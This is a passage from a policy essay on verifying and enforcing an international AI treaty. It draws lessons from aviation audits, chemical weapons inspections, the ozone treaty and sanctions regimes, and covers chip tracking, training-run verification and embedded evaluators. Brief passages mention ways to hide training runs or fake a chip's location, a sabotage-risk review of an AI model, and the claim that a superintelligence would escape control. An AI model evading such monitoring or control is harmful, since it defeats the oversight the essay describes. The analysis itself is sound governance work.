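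The programme completed 15 audits in 2025, according to ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. At that rate, auditing all 193 members would take almost thirteen years. States can also ask for a postponement, and seven activities were late that year for this or other reasons. The Philippines, which had an aerodrome score of 45 per cent, had its audit moved from March 2025 to September 2026. Auditors have never assessed six members, including Somalia and Yemen. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the programme in February 2026, sees a need to explore time limits on old results, but ICAO has not decided on any.

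Every question also counts equally in the main score. With 790 applicable questions, each is worth about 0.13 percentage points, so a missing form can lower the score as much as a missing inspector. ICAO has therefore added a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

The audits assess governments, so a well-run airline can operate from a country with a low score, and a high score can't rule out a crash. Fatal accidents on scheduled commercial flights fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident killed 260 people. Flying has become much safer since the audits began. ICAO attributes part of the improvement to better technology and other safety measures, and its figures don't show how much is due to the audits.

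An AI audit on this model would have the same limits. A government could have a good law and a capable testing institute while a developer in its territory hid a training run. The audit would still identify governments with no staff able to detect a hidden run, so other parties would know how much to trust those governments' reports.

### Chemical plants and the inspection nobody requests

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to sites. Companies declare their work with listed chemicals to their governments, which pass the figures on to the OPCW. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that parties had declared. Before the pandemic, they also carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, with roughly 5,000 sites subject to inspection. At that rate, they would visit an average site about once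 in twenty years, although they visit plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals far more often.

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including a military base. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, 31 of 41, vote to do so within 12 hours. The host country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and can then delay entry to the disputed site for up to 108 hours while inspectors monitor the exits.

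No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention appears to have requested a challenge inspection in nearly thirty years. A government that demands an inspection looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, may reveal how it gets its intelligence, and invites a similar demand in return. States have preferred less confrontational methods. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples on its own territory, and in Syria the organisation used fact-finding missions to investigate reported attacks. Supporters argue that the possibility of a challenge inspection deters cheating. That may be right, but the deterrent probably weakens as governments start to assume that nobody will request one.

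New START allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Because both sides expected to use their quota, an inspection implied no accusation. An AI treaty could give its technical body a similar quota and have it randomly choose some of the data centres it inspects.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

Verifying a compute threshold is easier than verifying most rules about software, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. An H100 chip performing about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second would take 10¹¹ seconds to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so 20,000 of them would take 58 days. A data centre of that size draws roughly 30 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company or satellite imagery.

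Finding the building doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. In a year those 20,000 chips could perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a secret run of 10²⁶ would take up 16 per cent of their time. To rule it out, inspectors would have to account for more than 84 per cent of the chips' time. With 200,000 chips, the same run would take up 1.6 per cent of the time, and inspectors would have to account for more than 98 per cent. Monitoring for any fixed threshold therefore has to be more complete as data centres grow.

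Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to locate existing chips, and tracking new chips from the factory onward. Several of these sources already exist for other purposes. For example, export-control officials investigate chip sales, although smugglers have still managed to get restricted chips into China.

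A chip can also help to prove its own location. A server sends it a coded message, the chip signs a reply with a key it cannot share, and the server times the exchange. Since a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

d ≤ 200 km/ms × t ÷ 2

where *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. The chip could answer late to seem farther away, but it could not seem nearer unless someone had extracted its key. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. A treaty would need it on every large cluster, with protection against tampering.

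Checking what the chips compute is harder. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors first determine whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. They want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to do this eventually, but these still need development, so inspectors would start with continuous physical access. Training has also become harder to distinguish from running a model, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and learn from the results, and much of that training looks like ordinary use.

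Yonadav Shavit suggested another approach in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer would save snapshots of a model during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, which would expose any later change to the snapshot without revealing anything about the model. Inspectors would then pick stretches of the training run at random and have trusted machines repeat them. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the record, repeating 60 stretches would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching it. In a run of 10,000 equal stretches, this would add only 0.6 per cent to the computation required. But the check works only on runs that the developer has declared.

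| Method | What it can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and export records | Who bought the chips | In use nationally, with no international register |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Timed signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Optional software, not required by any treaty |
| Inspectors in data centres | How many chips there are and how they are connected | Used in arms control, only proposed for an AI treaty |
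| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a declared record is genuine | Proposed |
| Tamper-resistant monitoring on chips | Whether a cluster is training a model | Proposed |

Baker and colleagues were fairly optimistic about verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They identified six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, using features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and information from staff, but warned that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. A treaty that entered into force soon would have to rely mainly on chip records, people in data centres and whistleblowers.

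### Evaluators inside the companies

Chip monitoring can show how large a training run was, but testing a model's capabilities requires access to the model. Some outsiders now have extensive access. The best-documented case is METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed the February version and a revised one from March, and explained how its two reviews differed. In May, it also reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research (METR, 2026). It promised to publish another review if Anthropic's updated public text changed in ways that materially affected its opinions.

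Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) included a statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A treaty could require the same statement, so that readers would know whether the redacted material mattered without seeing it.

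Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish. METR has published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic that month.

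OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter more than a redaction, because if a report on a dangerous capability appears a month after the model's release, governments can't act on it before the release.

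An international body would probably not get this much access. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could presumably choose others later. Treaty inspectors would instead have a legal right to enter, and some might come from rival countries. The American government would worry that a Chinese inspector with an employee's access could learn how to build the next model, and China would have the same worry about American inspectors. States can already reject individual inspectors from the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they would surely insist on the same right for AI.

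Finding enough qualified staff would also be a problem. Placing six evaluators at each of ten developers would require sixty people with very scarce skills, and visiting data centres would require more.

A more realistic arrangement would be for each country's AI safety institute to place staff at that country's developers, and for the treaty body to audit the institutes, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities. The treaty body's auditors could watch some of the tests and have a second institute repeat a sample of them, since small differences in method can change a score. An institute might be lenient towards a company its government is proud of, but this would be harder to hide if observers from other institutes attended the test. The observers would not have access to the model's weights or training methods.

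### Incidents that nobody reports

A country that reports no AI incidents may have safe systems or may not be looking for them. Aviation has the same problem, even though crashes are hard to hide. ICAO found that only 38 per cent of states had a process to ensure that serious incidents, the near-disasters from which others could learn, were investigated effectively. It also found that two-thirds had yet to set up reporting for accidents and incidents with dangerous goods. Only 63 per cent of accident investigation reports from 2019 to 2023 were completed on time, and only 19 per cent in Africa, according to industry figures in UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*.

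AI failures are easier to overlook, because the evidence often sits in a company's private logs. The treaty body would therefore need a second source, such as incidents that journalists, researchers, insurers or customers had found. It could then estimate the total with a method that biologists use to count animals:

N ≈ a × b ÷ m

Here *a* is the number of incidents that developers reported, *b* the number in the second source and *m* the number in both. If developers reported 60 serious incidents, outsiders found 40, and 12 were on both lists, the total would be about 200, and developers would have reported less than a third of them. The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. In practice a developer is more likely to report a failure that is already in the news, so the true total would probably be higher.

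The pattern of reports can also reveal under-reporting. In most industries near misses are far more common than disasters, so a developer that reports several serious failures and no near misses is probably leaving near misses out. A developer is also probably under-reporting if it reports 2 incidents per hundred million users while a competitor with similar products reports 40. The competitor may be more honest, and governments that punished it for the higher figure would encourage every developer to report less. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers since 1976, and the American aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

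Independent investigators need to examine the evidence from the worst incidents. ICAO reports that only 44 per cent of states have set up an independent authority to investigate aviation accidents. Independent investigation is just beginning in AI, where METR has investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A treaty could give independent investigators the right to see the logs.

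### Secrets and military projects

Governments and companies resist inspection partly because inspectors might learn things unrelated to the rules. The United States rejected a proposed verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention partly out of concern for proprietary information. Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept more openness about AI if they see it as more dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, but think avoiding a race justifies that risk.

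The Chemical Weapons Convention uses managed access to limit how much confidential information inspections expose. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, provided it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in other ways. This works when inspectors are looking for traces of a nerve agent, but in a data centre the computers are what they have come to inspect. They would need methods that reveal the amount of computation without its content, which is why the fingerprints and monitoring devices matter so much.

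A defence exemption is a more serious problem. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence, and a treaty on frontier AI might have to do the same to attract the leading military powers. The Chicago Convention also excludes military aircraft, but this does little to weaken civil safety rules because military aircraft are easy to tell apart from airliners. AI chips used for military work can't be distinguished this way from those used for commercial work. A company can train both kinds of model in the same building, and a government could describe almost any large training run as defence work.

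If a party declared a fifth of the computing time on those 20,000 chips secret, the exemption would cover 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, enough for a training run above the threshold. Inspectors could not tell whether the chips were being used for military planning or to train a prohibited model. The exemption would therefore make it impossible to verify that civilian developers were complying with the rule as well.

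The treaty could instead cover military computing but limit what inspectors see there. States would declare all their large clusters, and monitoring devices would confirm only that no single run exceeded the threshold. Nuclear safeguards offer a partial precedent. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from normal inspection to fuel a submarine, but it must first agree special arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state's own law can also add an exemption that the treaty lacks. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers military sites, but the US law that implemented it in 1998 allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

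### Developers that operate in several states

An AI company may train one model in data centres in both Texas and the Gulf. If each government counts only the computing on its own territory, the company can use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one country and 5 × 10²⁵ in the other, and neither government will report a run above 10²⁶, although the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The standard therefore has to apply to the total compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are, and the host states have to exchange their records.

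Someone also has to be responsible for adding up the figures. Aviation faced a similar problem of assigning responsibility when airlines began to fly aircraft registered abroad. Article 83 *bis* of the Chicago Convention lets the country of registration transfer certain safety duties to the country where the airline is based. ICAO found that most states that had ratified the article either had not changed their own laws to recognise such transfers or had agreements that fell short of the requirements. This made it unclear who was responsible for the aircraft and increased the safety risk.

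An AI treaty could make the state where a developer has its headquarters responsible for the developer's compute total, and require each state hosting its data centres to confirm the number of chips and the hours they ran. A small country with one large foreign-owned data centre might not have the staff for this. In aviation, ICAO allows states with too few staff to delegate oversight to a regional organisation or another state, but they remain responsible for the result and still need enough staff to understand the reports they receive. If the headquarters state were outside the treaty, the host states would have to obtain the records from the developer themselves, perhaps as a condition of its licence to operate there.

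## Responding when a party does not comply

Under most treaties, the parties first offer a state that has broken a rule advice and money, and keep penalties in reserve. A conference can also declare a party in breach, suspend some of its rights, ask other parties to stop trading with it, or refer the case to the UN Security Council. These measures have worked fairly often against small and medium-sized states, and against breaches that cost little to correct, but it is hard to find a case where they made a great power give up something it badly wanted.

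### Help first: the ozone treaty

UNEP's *Annex IV* sets out the Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure. A case can begin in three ways. One party can submit evidence against another, the secretariat can notice a problem in the data, or a government can report itself if it has tried to comply and failed. When one party accuses another, the secretariat forwards the complaint within two weeks, and the accused government has three months to reply. An Implementation Committee of ten elected parties then looks for an "amicable solution" and sends its recommendations to the full meeting of the parties. A party involved in a case can't help write the recommendations on it, even if it sits on the committee.

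Some governments report their own non-compliance. In 2025 Israel reported that it had consumed 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, against a limit of 1.6 tonnes. It said it was working on a plan to return to compliance, according to UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*.

Under UNEP's *Annex V*, the parties can next offer assistance, issue a caution, or suspend specific rights under the Protocol, including the right to trade in controlled substances. The money for assistance comes mainly from the Multilateral Fund, which richer parties finance and only developing countries can use. At one recent meeting the fund's executive committee approved projects worth more than $111 million, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026).

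Publicly finding a party in non-compliance can be enough to make it comply when the duty is easy to meet. In 2025 the parties declared Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and São Tomé and Príncipe in non-compliance for missing the deadline to report their 2024 data. By July 2026 all except Armenia had reported.

Russia was a harder case. In 1995 it told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it could not stop producing CFCs by the deadline at the start of 1996. The parties made international funding depend on Russia's progress and asked it to limit its exports, which it resented. Donors then paid to close the factories, and production ended in 2000. Victor concluded in *The Early Operation of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that the committee was central to managing individual cases during the procedure's first six years.

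The parties first formally suspended a party's rights in 2025, more than thirty years after they adopted the list of measures. North Korea had exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and promised to return to compliance by 2023, but it exceeded the limits in its own plan in 2021, 2023 and 2024. After several cautions, the parties suspended all trade in HCFCs with it. North Korea called this wholly unacceptable and replied that its plan had depended on equipment and technology that never arrived. UN sanctions over its nuclear weapons had made such deliveries very difficult. North Korea also produces HCFCs, so a trade ban may have a limited effect. As of July 2026, it had not reported its data for 2025.

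An AI treaty could use a similar fund to pay for inspectors in countries that host data centres but have few qualified officials. The conference could then withhold money from those countries if they did not comply. It could not put the same pressure on the United States or China, which would be paying into the fund.

### CFC-11 and the limits of publicity

The unexpected CFC-11 emissions involved a much more powerful country, China. Scientists traced about half of the emissions to the east of the country, and UNEP said there were too few monitoring stations to locate the source of the rest. The US atmospheric agency NOAA (2021) said the global increase in emissions indicated a violation of the Protocol.

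The parties never formally found China in non-compliance. They adopted decisions reminding every party to report its production and fight illegal trade, while campaigners published evidence that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to their 2008 to 2012 average, and eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the decline, according to Science News. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* says timely reporting and the response of Chinese industry and government may have avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

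This is the best evidence that a conference can influence a great power without imposing a penalty. But the offenders were mostly small companies breaking Chinese law, and the government gave up little by closing them. A conference would probably have less influence over a secret training run that the government itself had ordered.

Enforcement also came too late to undo all the harm. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reported that the illegal production could have put between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11 into new products, from which it will leak for years. AI model weights that have spread online would be at least as hard to remove.

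The parties have since funded detection. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects on atmospheric monitoring and another $1.8 million to run three planned stations.

### Stopping the trade in wildlife

CITES, the 1973 treaty on trade in endangered species, uses trade penalties much more readily. Its Standing Committee, a smaller group elected by the parties, can recommend that all parties stop commercial trade in protected species with a country that breaks the rules. The usual reasons are an inadequate wildlife law or years of missing reports. The recommendation isn't binding, but governments generally follow it, partly because customs officers can easily refuse a permit from a listed country.

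In 1991 the committee recommended a suspension against Thailand. Thailand then passed a new wildlife law, and the committee lifted the suspension the following year. Mexico faced a suspension in March 2023 for failing to protect the vaquita, a small porpoise that drowns in illegal fishing nets. It submitted a better plan and regained its trade in less than three weeks. But only about ten vaquitas were left, and a plan could not by itself stop the illegal fishing. If a conference lifts a penalty as soon as a government promises to improve, the government may do little to keep that promise.

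Powerful countries have received gentler treatment. In 1993 the committee criticised China and Taiwan over the trade in rhino horn and tiger parts, and invited parties to consider trade restrictions. The American government formally found that both were undermining the treaty. In 1994 it banned wildlife imports from Taiwan but not from China, even though Taiwan wasn't a party to the treaty.

### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

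The Kyoto Protocol had one of the most precise penalties in any environmental treaty. Each developed country with a target received an allowance of greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. If it emitted more, the protocol's enforcement branch, a panel of ten experts, would reduce its allowance for the next period:

A₂′ = A₂ − 1.3 × (E₁ − A₁)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the allowances for the two periods and E₁ is the country's emissions in the first. The extra 30 per cent is equivalent to compound interest of about 5.4 per cent a year over five years. The country also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and could not sell emission allowances in the meantime.

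Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, which gave it an allowance of about 2.8 billion tonnes for 2008–2012. It emitted roughly 3.5 billion. The protocol's enforcement branch would have deducted the excess plus a 30 per cent penalty from Canada's next allowance, a total of about 900 million tonnes, or more than a year of Canadian emissions. In December 2011 the Canadian government announced that it was withdrawing from the protocol, and its environment minister said that staying would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, two weeks before the period ended.

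The penalty had other weaknesses. Each country negotiated its next allowance, so it could ask for a larger one to cover the deduction or refuse to take a target at all, as Japan and Russia did. The protocol also required an amendment for binding consequences, but the parties adopted the compliance rules by an ordinary decision.

The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch had more success with smaller problems. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because Greece's system for measuring its emissions was inadequate. Greece corrected the system and returned within the year. Deducting from a state's future allowance would make little sense as a penalty for breaching a compute threshold, since a state that had trained a forbidden model would still have the model.

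### Syria loses its vote

In July 2020 the Executive Council of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it had used in three attacks in March 2017 and the facilities involved. Syria declared nothing. The treaty lets the conference of the parties suspend the rights of a party that ignores such a request, and in April 2021 the conference used this power for the first time, against Syria.

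OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights in the organisation (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021). Abstentions don't count, so the motion needed 68 of 102 votes and got 87, or 85 per cent. China and Russia voted against it, and Russia's UN ambassador said that Western governments were really seeking regime change. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the council or hold office in the organisation, but all its obligations continued (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021).

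Losing its vote seems to have had little effect on Bashar al-Assad's government. In November 2023 the conference recommended collective measures for the first time, asking parties to prevent the transfer of certain chemicals, equipment and technology to Syria. It also sent the decision to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council (OPCW, 2023).

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into undeclared sites. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). The conference had already authorised the council to restore Syria's rights, specifying that its decision set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026 (Taha, *Syria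 regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

A vote would matter more in an AI treaty whose conference regularly changed the thresholds. But if the conference took away the American vote and then lowered a threshold, the United States would probably leave, and the new threshold would no longer apply to most of the largest training runs.

### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only international body that can order all states to impose sanctions, and it can also authorise force. Its record on weapons treaties is mixed. The International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to it in 2006, and several rounds of sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, Iran then exceeded the agreed limits, and the UN sanctions returned in September 2025. North Korea has been under UN sanctions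 since its first nuclear test in 2006 but has kept building weapons.

The Security Council also contributed to the largest success in Syria. In 2013, after the United States had threatened air strikes, it agreed with Russia on a plan to destroy Syria's declared chemical weapons, and the council made the plan binding. Western governments later proposed sanctions for further chemical attacks, but Russia and China vetoed the sanctions.

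The United States and China are permanent members of the UN Security Council and could veto any resolution against themselves. Referring an AI case to the council could therefore work only against another country, and only if neither they nor Russia, Britain or France wanted to protect it.

### Two theories of why states comply

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who set out the managerial view in 1993, argued that most states intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most failures to ambiguous text, a lack of money or trained officials, or change that takes longer than expected. Sanctions are expensive for the countries that impose them, so governments use them rarely and mostly against weak states. They preferred to clarify the rules, demand explanations and provide help.

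George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with the enforcement view. They accepted that compliance is high but argued that this is because most treaties ask for little that governments would not have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it requires a large departure from that. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating while others comply, so the larger the punishment has to be. In simple terms, a state that weighs only costs and benefits will comply if

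p × L > G

where G is its gain from cheating, L the loss if the others punish it, and p the chance that they do. If a secret training run were worth $30 billion to a country and the chance of punishment were 60 per cent, the punishment would have to cost it more than $50 billion.

The late ozone data and the Greek emissions records fit the managerial view well, because the governments involved had fixable administrative problems and little reason to cheat. The CFC-11 case mostly fits it too, since publicity and domestic inspections were enough. Canada fits the enforcement view better, because it had competent officials and understood its target, but meeting the target had become expensive and leaving carried little penalty. The wildlife suspensions also support the enforcement view, although Thailand's problem was partly an inadequate law, as managerial writers would expect. Both methods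 were used in the Russian CFC case, and it is difficult to say which mattered more.

Neither theory explains Syria or North Korea well. A supporter of the managerial theory could say that North Korea never received the promised help. A supporter of the enforcement theory could say that the penalties were too small for governments already under heavy sanctions.

States also choose which treaties to join, which complicates every comparison. Suppose 60 countries that intend to test advanced AI models anyway join a treaty requiring tests, while 40 that don't intend to test stay out. Compliance among the parties would be almost perfect even if the treaty had changed nothing. The United States never ratified Kyoto, so its emissions don't count as a breach. Syria, by contrast, joined the chemical weapons treaty under threat of attack and then broke it.

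The Montreal Protocol is less vulnerable to this problem because it banned trade in controlled substances with non-parties. That gave reluctant governments a reason to join, and every country eventually did. Most then complied, with financial help. The threat to trade seems to have been most useful in getting countries to join, and the financial help in keeping them compliant. In July 2026 the secretariat reported no cases of trade with non-parties for 2024 or 2025.

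The United States and China would be unlikely to ratify rules they expected to break. A few years of full compliance with a mild AI treaty would therefore be weak evidence that they would accept a threshold that stopped one of their own training runs.

### Certifying countries and closing markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed proposal for using trade to enforce AI standards. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a country would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them. Its regulator might, for example, license the development of every model above 10²⁴ FLOP and every data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, which would reduce the risk that international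 inspectors learn how to build a frontier model. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it.

Certified countries would refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and models to them. In a stronger version, a country could keep its certificate only if its own law contained these trade restrictions. Trager and colleagues point out that governments normally have to agree to impose sanctions, and each hopes that others will bear the cost. Here, sanctions would apply automatically unless governments agreed to avoid them.

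The American aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and can restrict their airlines' flights to the United States. It downgraded India in January 2014, which prevented Indian airlines from adding routes to the United States. It restored India's rating about fourteen months later, after India had hired more inspectors. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on public lists, which makes banks cautious about dealing with them. Pakistan was on its "grey list" from 2018 to 2022 and completed two long action plans to get off it.

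Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study that found treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their intended effects. This supports the enforcement view, though governments may add trade provisions mostly to treaties they already care about.

Certification could work well against a country that wants to host data centres or sell AI services but has no large home market. It would be much weaker against the United States. Companies worldwide rely on American models, so a government that banned them would harm its own economy before it harmed America's. It could also expect tariffs and visa restrictions like those the American government threatened over the shipping framework. FATF's treatment of Russia suggests that a powerful country may also escape the strongest penalty. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted it, despite repeated Ukrainian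 requests.

China would be an easier target if the United States and its allies were all certified, because they could exclude Chinese AI services from a large part of the world market. They would have more trouble excluding the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish, because anyone can download them and a customs officer can't tell whether a manufacturer used one to write the software in a washing machine.

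Trager and colleagues accept that the stronger version could collapse if a large member left, because others might then follow. Suppose the United States accounts for 40 per cent of world spending on AI, and China, the EU and everyone else for 20 per cent each. If the United States leaves, China can stay and keep access to the EU and the rest, or leave and sell to the United States. Either choice gives it access to 40 per cent of the market. If China leaves too, the EU has access to 20 per cent of the market by staying and 60 per cent by leaving.

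A milder penalty might be more useful against the leading powers. If an AI treaty made parties recognise one another's capability tests, a party in breach could lose that recognition. Its developers could still sell abroad, but would have to pass separate tests in each market. Governments could bear the cost of this more easily than that of a ban, and if the United States were in breach, American developers would have a reason to press Washington to comply.

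### Denying chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits parties from selling AI chips, and in most cases the machines that make them, to non-parties. If that proved insufficient, parties could also stop non-parties from renting chips remotely or using AI models online. Countries would then have a reason to join, since members could buy chips and use them under supervision.

The supply chain makes this plausible. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory that AI chips use. A country outside this group could not replace these suppliers for many years.

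Denial works slowly, though, because it doesn't affect chips already in place. Suppose a state's chips last five years and are evenly spread in age, so it loses a fifth of its original stock each year. If *g* is again the yearly gain from better training methods, the state's effective capacity after *t* years, relative to the start, will be (1 − t/5) × gᵗ.

| Years of denial | Chips left | Effective capacity, g = 2 | Effective capacity, g = 3 |
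|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 60% | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 20% | 3.2 | 16.2 |

A state denied chips would fall behind rivals who kept buying them, but for at least four years it could train more capable models than it could on the day the denial began. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on better training methods, which would reduce *g* among the parties but not necessarily in a state outside the agreement.

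The United States has tried chip denial against China since October 2022. The controls have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive there, but smuggling continues, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging chip supply chain. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, then suspended them after a deal with the United States. That December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Even against a rival, the United States finds it hard to maintain a sanction that costs an American company billions in sales.

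Denying chips to the United States would require Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to act together against a country all three rely on for their defence. They have the technical ability to do this, but it is very hard to imagine them doing it.

### Thirty-six hours to reply

Scher and colleagues give disputes a much faster timetable than existing treaties do.

1. A party that suspects a violation notifies the other party, the Director-General and the Executive Council.
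2. The accused party acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
3. If the explanation isn't satisfactory, the complaining party can ask the council for help, including a challenge inspection. If the council approves one by consensus, the host has to grant access within 24 hours.
4. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the party give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

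The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for an explanation, and the Montreal Protocol three months. Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long. By the figures used earlier, a hidden cluster of 20,000 H100 chips would need about 14 hours to perform the 10²⁴ operations that the draft prohibits, so the run could be over before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint. The timetable is fast enough only if inspectors already know where the large clusters are. The draft also sets no deadline for the council's decision in the last step.

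Protective Actions range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to air strikes on data centres. A state may take them against a party or a non-party if it has credible evidence that someone is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in violation of the agreement. They must be proportionate and, except in an emergency, a last resort after sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacking state must publicly explain its target and the conditions for stopping. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action afterwards. In an earlier version, *Article XII* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council also reports to the conference of the parties.

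MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that states that understood the danger might attack anyway, so the agreement should give them alternatives and limit what they do. That is a reasonable argument for writing rules in advance, but the legal basis is weaker. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend this right to an attack that is about to happen, but few lawyers would count a training run as one. A state that never joined would also not have accepted the promise not to retaliate.

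The precedents Scher and colleagues cite concern weaker states, mainly Iraq and Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The strikes did serious damage, but inspectors lost much of their access to what remained.

Neither the procedure nor the threat of force would work well against the United States or China, the two countries that run the agreement. The council decides by consensus, and the dispute article doesn't make an accused member abstain, so either country could block a finding against itself. The Montreal Protocol's rule that a party can't help write recommendations on its own case would help, but in a council of two it would leave the accuser to decide alone. An air strike on a data centre in either country would risk nuclear war.

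What remains is reciprocity. If China found that the United States was cheating, it could resume training too. This can deter a breach when

G < V × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

where G is the one-time gain from cheating, V is what a year of mutual restraint is worth to the cheater, and δ is the weight it gives to each following year compared with the one before. With δ at 0.9, cheating has to bring more than nine years' worth of benefits to be worthwhile. The difficulty is that a government might expect a secret project to give it such a lead that the other side could never catch up, in which case later retaliation would not worry it. MIRI's researchers answer that nobody would win such a race, because the resulting system would escape everyone's control. If both governments believed this, they would need little enforcement between themselves. If either doubted it, the conference would have few ways to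 change its mind.

### Leaving the treaty

A state that dislikes a penalty can usually withdraw from the treaty, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The other parties have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid, and the dispute made no practical difference to its weapons programme.

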